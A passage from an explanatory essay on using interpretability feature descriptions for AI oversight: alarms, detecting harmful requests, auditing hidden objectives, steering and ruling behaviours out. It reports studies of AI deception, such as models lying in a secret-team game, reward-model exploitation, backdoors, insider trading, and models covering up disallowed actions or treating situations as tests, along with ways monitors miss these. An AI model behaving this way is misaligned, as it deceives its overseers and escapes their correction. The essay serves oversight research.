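| Ships | 100% | 80% |
| Ships and steam engines | 100% | 100% |

If 90% is the threshold for having one main function, the same neuron passes under four of the six combinations and fails under the other two. Cammarata argues that weak activations mostly add related things and seldom turn a clear neuron into an arbitrary mixture. In small samples limited to strong activations, he estimates that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures.

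Languages and cultures also divide things differently. *polysemanticity is a misnomer* describes a hypothetical culture with separate concepts for a gate for pedestrians and a gate for vehicles. To someone from that culture, the English word "gate" might seem to have two meanings, although English speakers see one. Cammarata thinks that little in interpretability depends on settling what counts as one thing, and that why things share a neuron matters more.

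inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% claim. Sample size should not be a problem, since 400 randomly chosen poles would give an estimate accurate to about 3 percentage points. The rules matter more. The researchers would have to fix the activation threshold, and decide how closely related two things must be to count as one, before anyone looks at the neurons. Several people would then label the same poles independently, to show how much the result depends on the labeller.

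The labellers also shouldn't know where the examples come from. Some sets should come from random directions, because Bolukbasi and colleagues' readers found patterns in those as often as in neurons. Others should be fakes that combine the examples of two unrelated neurons. If labellers find one main function with related offshoots in 90% of real poles and 10% of fakes, the families are probably real. If they find this pattern in 70% of fakes, much of the 90% reflects people's ability to find connections between unrelated things.

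Blind labelling can't show whether the network uses the pattern that labellers see. They might all agree that neuron 4e:55 responds to V shapes, while later layers use it only to help recognise cats and cars.

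## What the oversight of AI systems needs from a feature description

People who oversee an AI system need to notice when it does something harmful, find out why, stop it, and judge whether it could happen in other circumstances. They can do much of this without knowing how many of its neurons have a single function. A feature description that is good enough for one of these tasks may be useless for another.

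Two leading interpretability teams have turned towards such practical uses. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025 that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to work that directly solves safety problems. Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year, which Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor them by reading what they write may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators want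 to know what led to those decisions. Anthropic's team now concentrates on catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

### Raising an alarm

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 transcripts of conversations with an AI system, and 100 of them are harmful. The company uses one unit as an alarm, flagging a transcript whenever the unit's activation rises above a threshold. Here are the results for a high and a low threshold:

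| Threshold | Harmful transcripts flagged | Harmless transcripts flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 10 | 80% | 40% |
| Low | 90 | 9,000 | 1% | 90% |

The unit's top examples all come from the 50 transcripts above the high threshold. Most are harmful, so reading them gives a fair idea of the precision at that threshold. But a reader can learn almost nothing about recall from them, because they would look the same whether the alarm had missed 6 harmful transcripts or 6,000.

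Reading a random sample of the other 999,950 transcripts hardly helps. Only 60 of them are harmful, so a sample of 1,000 has about a 6% chance of including any. To estimate recall, the company has to find harmful transcripts in some other way, for example through user complaints, and count how many of them set off the alarm.

The low threshold catches far more, but reading 9,090 transcripts at three minutes each would take about 455 hours. A precision of 1% is still 100 times the rate of harm among all the transcripts, so the company could use the unit as a first filter and a slower, more careful check as a second. If the second check kept 90% of the harmful transcripts and 1% of the harmless ones, 81 harmful and 90 harmless transcripts would remain. Precision would then be 47%, and recall 81%.

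Tests with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples can make an alarm look much better than it is. The low threshold flags 90% of harmful transcripts and 0.9% of harmless ones. On a test with 100 of each, it would flag 90 of the harmful transcripts and about one of the harmless ones, for a precision of 99%. On the company's real transcripts, the same alarm has a precision of 1%.

The judge that used the descriptions by Tigges and colleagues was 95% accurate, but an alarm that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless transcripts would flag about 50,000 of them here. These would include the ones that most resemble harmful conversations, such as a nurse's question about overdoses or a novelist's about poison. The best description for an alarm therefore includes real inputs near the threshold, both harmful and harmless.

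### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well SAE features detect requests with harmful intent. They compared the features with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of a layer's activations, with weights fitted to labelled examples. A probe is a unit like any other direction, except that people decide in advance what it should detect.

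To make the task difficult, the researchers added jailbreaks to some harmful requests and made others harmless, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. They trained the detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others, which came from different sources and included jailbreaks and alterations that the training examples lacked. All the activations came from one layer of a chat model, Gemma 2 9B.

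The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new kinds of request. The best single SAE feature couldn't separate the training examples properly. A combination of about 20 features could, and it also worked on new examples of the same kinds, but it did distinctly worse on the new kinds of request. Training the SAE further on chats closed only about half the gap. A probe given only the SAE's reconstruction of the layer also did worse on the new kinds, so the SAE had probably lost some of the relevant information.

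One explanation Smith and colleagues considered is that the model has no single concept of harmful intent, so the probe combines many concepts. The other is that the model has such a concept but the SAE failed to learn it. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment is weaker evidence about SAEs than it seems. Even an SAE that perfectly divided a model's activity into understandable concepts might not make a better detector, he argued, because a classifier that uses only a few concepts won't necessarily work better on unfamiliar inputs.

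Another participant in that discussion suggested that the model's concept of harm might differ slightly from the one behind the researchers' labels. If so, a probe fitted to people's labels would be the right detector for catching what people consider harmful, but predicting which requests the model will refuse would require a detector for the model's own concept.

Other comparisons favour simple detectors when labelled examples exist. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that SAE-based probes sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward in a way its trainers didn't intend, such as cheating on a test. The probes need little enough compute to run while the model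 works.

Descriptions are more useful when nobody has labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons as detectors by looking at their top examples, automated descriptions and J-lens words, with no further training. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar texts, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So a company could reasonably use descriptions to choose a neuron as its first detector for a new kind of harm, then replace that neuron with a probe after collecting enough cases.

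### Features with the label "deception"

A unit's label often names the subject of the texts that activate it, which an overseer may mistake for something the model is doing. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested this with a game in which players belong to secret teams. They gave each language model an invented record of the earlier rounds and made it the hidden leader of one team. The other players asked which team it was on. An honest answer would probably lose the game, and breaking a rule against lying carried no real penalty. All 38 models lied at least once, although the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30.

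The researchers then examined SAE features from a Gemma model while it lied. Features automatically labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" stayed inactive in most of the examples. Only one of the features the researchers expected to respond, "secrecy in interactions", fired reliably.

The labels may accurately describe the texts they came from. A feature for "deception and betrayal" could respond to stories and articles about betrayal, whereas a model that lies about its team writes a short, ordinary sentence that mentions neither deception nor betrayal. The secrecy feature may not detect lying any better, because the game involves secret teams whether or not anyone lies. Testing this would require comparing the feature's activations on lies and on honest answers in the same game.

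DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried a method that didn't rely on labels. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts that offered a chance to trade shares on inside information, and sorted its responses by whether it made the trade. For each SAE feature they calculated

difference = |average activation when it trades − average activation when it refuses|

The two kinds of response formed visibly separate groups when the researchers plotted the features' activations. This is promising, but it doesn't show that the features detect dishonesty. The features that differed most between the two groups had labels such as "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns", which would also fit an honest trade. With about 65,000 features and only 149 prompts, some large differences will also arise by chance. If each feature had a one in 1,000 chance of differing that much by chance alone, about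 65 would. Testing the selected features on new prompts, including some for legal trades, would address both problems.

### Searching a model for hidden behaviour

An auditor who doesn't know what is wrong with a model can tolerate much rougher descriptions. The auditor uses them to decide where to look, then checks each lead with experiments, so a misleading label wastes a few minutes. Even a vague label may be enough to start an investigation.

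Suppose a hidden behaviour involves five features, and each label has only a 40% chance of mentioning anything relevant. If the labels fail independently, the chance that at least one of them gives the auditor a lead is

1 − 0.6⁵ = 92%

Suppose the search also returns 295 irrelevant features. Checking all 300 at five minutes each would take 25 hours, which is a reasonable amount of time to spend finding a serious problem in a widely used model.

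This calculation depends heavily on the labels failing independently. If all five came from the same procedure and the same collection of texts, they may all miss the behaviour for the same reason, and the chance of a lead could be as low as 40%. The inactive deception features suggest this can happen. An auditor can reduce the risk by using labels from different sources, such as top examples, output words and connections to later features.

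Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of search in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to do whatever it predicted would earn high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training, even if that meant exploiting those programs' errors. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found it, using methods that included SAEs, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

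The investigation may not have needed SAEs. Marks later pointed out that semantic search, which finds texts by meaning instead of exact wording, had worked well as an alternative in this audit. Marks thinks the result mainly shows that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than people had realised. However, an outside auditor may not have the training data. *AuditBench* (2026) offers a way to compare auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours.

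*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which one language model turns a list of activations into a written description, and another tries to recover the activations from the description alone. The pair is trained to make the recovered activations match the originals. The description covers the whole activity at one point in a text, so an auditor doesn't have to choose features first.

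AI agents with these descriptions did better than agents with other tools on a test that required a full investigation of a deliberately misaligned model, and they could succeed without the training data. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction of the activations, and a wrong description can still help with that, so the researchers checked important findings with independent methods.

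Shone and Dunlap narrowed the search differently, by comparing each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron before finetuning. They studied three kinds of trained behaviour: backdoors, where a trigger sets off hidden behaviour; emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely; and subliminal learning, where a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Finetuning mostly reused functions neurons already had, so a description of the original neuron may still be a useful clue.

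Marks argues that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that SAEs are powerful for discovering unknown concepts, even if they are less effective for acting on known ones. Smith and colleagues, for example, discovered from SAE features that their harmful and harmless requests differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. They removed these differences before comparing the detectors.

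They suspected they could have found the differences without SAEs, given more time, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports similar success with simpler tools. A rough label is good enough for search, but so are many clues that are easier to get. The label is most useful when those clues are missing, for example because the model's outputs look normal and its training data is unavailable.

### Changing behaviour by steering

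Someone who wants to change what a model does needs to know a unit's effect. The automated description of the neuron that adds "John" doesn't include that name, so someone trying to suppress the name would have no reason to choose that neuron. Shone and Dunlap included J-lens words when selecting neurons for steering, and found that the neurons' output vectors changed behaviour about as well as vectors from trained methods.

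DeLeeuw and colleagues selected features by their labels and had much less success. In Llama 3.3 70B, they set more than 100 deception-related features to the lowest or highest setting, one at a time, and the model kept lying about its team. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning them, so the tool itself worked. A feature may control whether a model talks about deception without controlling whether it deceives. The lies might also depend on several features, in which case changing one at a time would not be enough.

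Choosing a feature by its role in the network can work better. Goel and colleagues at Anthropic used connections to later features to identify the desperation feature that leads to blackmail. In earlier work there, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues studied how pressure to avoid harm can distort answers to multiple-choice questions. Steering one feature, chosen for its role in the circuit, raised accuracy from 48.1% to 93%.

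Steering doesn't always require a feature, though. A common method collects texts that show a behaviour and texts that don't, then takes the difference between the average activations:

steering vector = average with the behaviour − average without it

These averages are prototypes in the psychologist's sense. In the discussion that Marks joined, one researcher reported that such vectors had worked well for both classifying texts and steering. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, simple steering also beat more complex methods at changing whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated a situation as a test.

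A direction that detects a behaviour well can still be a poor way to control it. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 language models. Anthropic had published six questions for detecting such models, but a probe direction built from those questions worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger did better, but someone who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know its trigger. No single change switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. Multiple-choice tests missed some of the damage, which appeared only when the models had to write answers.

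The effect can also depend on how strongly one steers. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose that steering at strength s affects the scores for two languages through later units:

French = max(0, s)

German = 3 × max(0, s − 4)

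French leads by 2 to 0 at a strength of 2, but German leads by 12 to 8 at a strength of 8. Someone who described the vector based on the weaker setting would conclude that it makes the model write French, which would be wrong at the stronger setting.

Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered towards one task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated third. Ordinary features aren't trained to do this, so they may be more predictable. Even so, anyone who plans to steer with a feature should measure its effects at the strength they intend to use, and in combination with any other changes.

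Descriptions of inputs can still help with steering when the goal is to remove something from a model's decisions. Marks gives the example of a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies and relies too much on gender. Marks and colleagues went through the classifier's SAE features and removed those related to gender. They didn't need labelled examples that separated gender from profession, which a probe would have required. Deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, so this case was easier than they had thought.

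Marks believes that most of interpretability's value will come from harder cases, in which no available data separates the unwanted reasoning from the wanted reasoning. For example, a model that answers truthfully and one that tells people what they already believe will give the same answers whenever people are right. Another participant doubted that this would often matter, because anyone willing to put serious effort into interpretability could put the same effort into creating better data.

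### Ruling a behaviour out

The hardest use of a description is to show that a unit never does something, or that a model doesn't. Suppose an auditor reads n randomly chosen activations of a unit and finds only one mode. If a second mode accounts for a share q of all the unit's activations, the chance that the sample contains none of it is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest share that would still go unseen at least 5% of the time is

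q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3 divided by n.

| Random activations without a second mode | Share that a second mode could still have |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A unit's twenty top examples can't limit how common an unseen mode might be, because they are not a random sample. Even 300 random activations can miss a mode with a 1% share. If the unit fires a million times a day, that mode would occur 10,000 times a day.

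An auditor who wants the 1% limit to hold for 1,000 units at once needs a larger sample from each. Keeping the total chance of error at 5% allows 0.005% per unit, which requires about 985 activations from each instead of 300. That comes to nearly a million activations, so a language model would have to read most of them and be able to recognise a second mode.

These limits apply only to the kind of text the auditor sampled. A mode that accounts for 0.1% of a unit's activations in ordinary conversations could account for half of its activations in some unusual setting. testingthewaters therefore argues that the choice of texts determines how hard interpretability is, and offers a simple test of whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt would.

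Most ordinary text is poorly suited to that test because a reader can usually guess what a model will do with it. Besides jailbreaks and nonsense, testingthewaters suggests using glitch tokens, which are rare pieces of text that cause strange behaviour, and material that developers emphasise in training, such as system prompts and the documents that set out how a model should behave. Patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself would be especially informative. A description drawn from existing texts can't include a newly invented pattern, but a description of what the unit computes might still predict the unit's response to it.

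Auditors cannot test every unusual kind of text, but it is reasonable to require that the texts they test match the claim they make. An auditor who wants to claim that a unit has no second mode in medical conversations can sample medical conversations. To claim the same about deliberate attacks, the auditor needs examples of attacks, and the result may not apply to new ones.

A claim about a whole model also depends on every unit that could produce the behaviour. Some researchers hoped that SAEs would eventually let them list all of a model's features and check that none was dangerous, a plan Marks calls "enumerative safety". The list would have to be complete and accurate, and even a correctly labelled feature can fail to fire on relevant inputs because of feature absorption. Smith and colleagues think current SAEs are far from finding a model's true set of concepts, and they are unsure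 that such a set exists.

A model can seem to have lost a behaviour when it has not. Unlearning methods train a model to forget hazardous knowledge, and researchers often judge them by whether the model then does worse on a test of that knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined public models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. By tracing the neurons involved, they found that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An auditor who relied on a low test score could have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.
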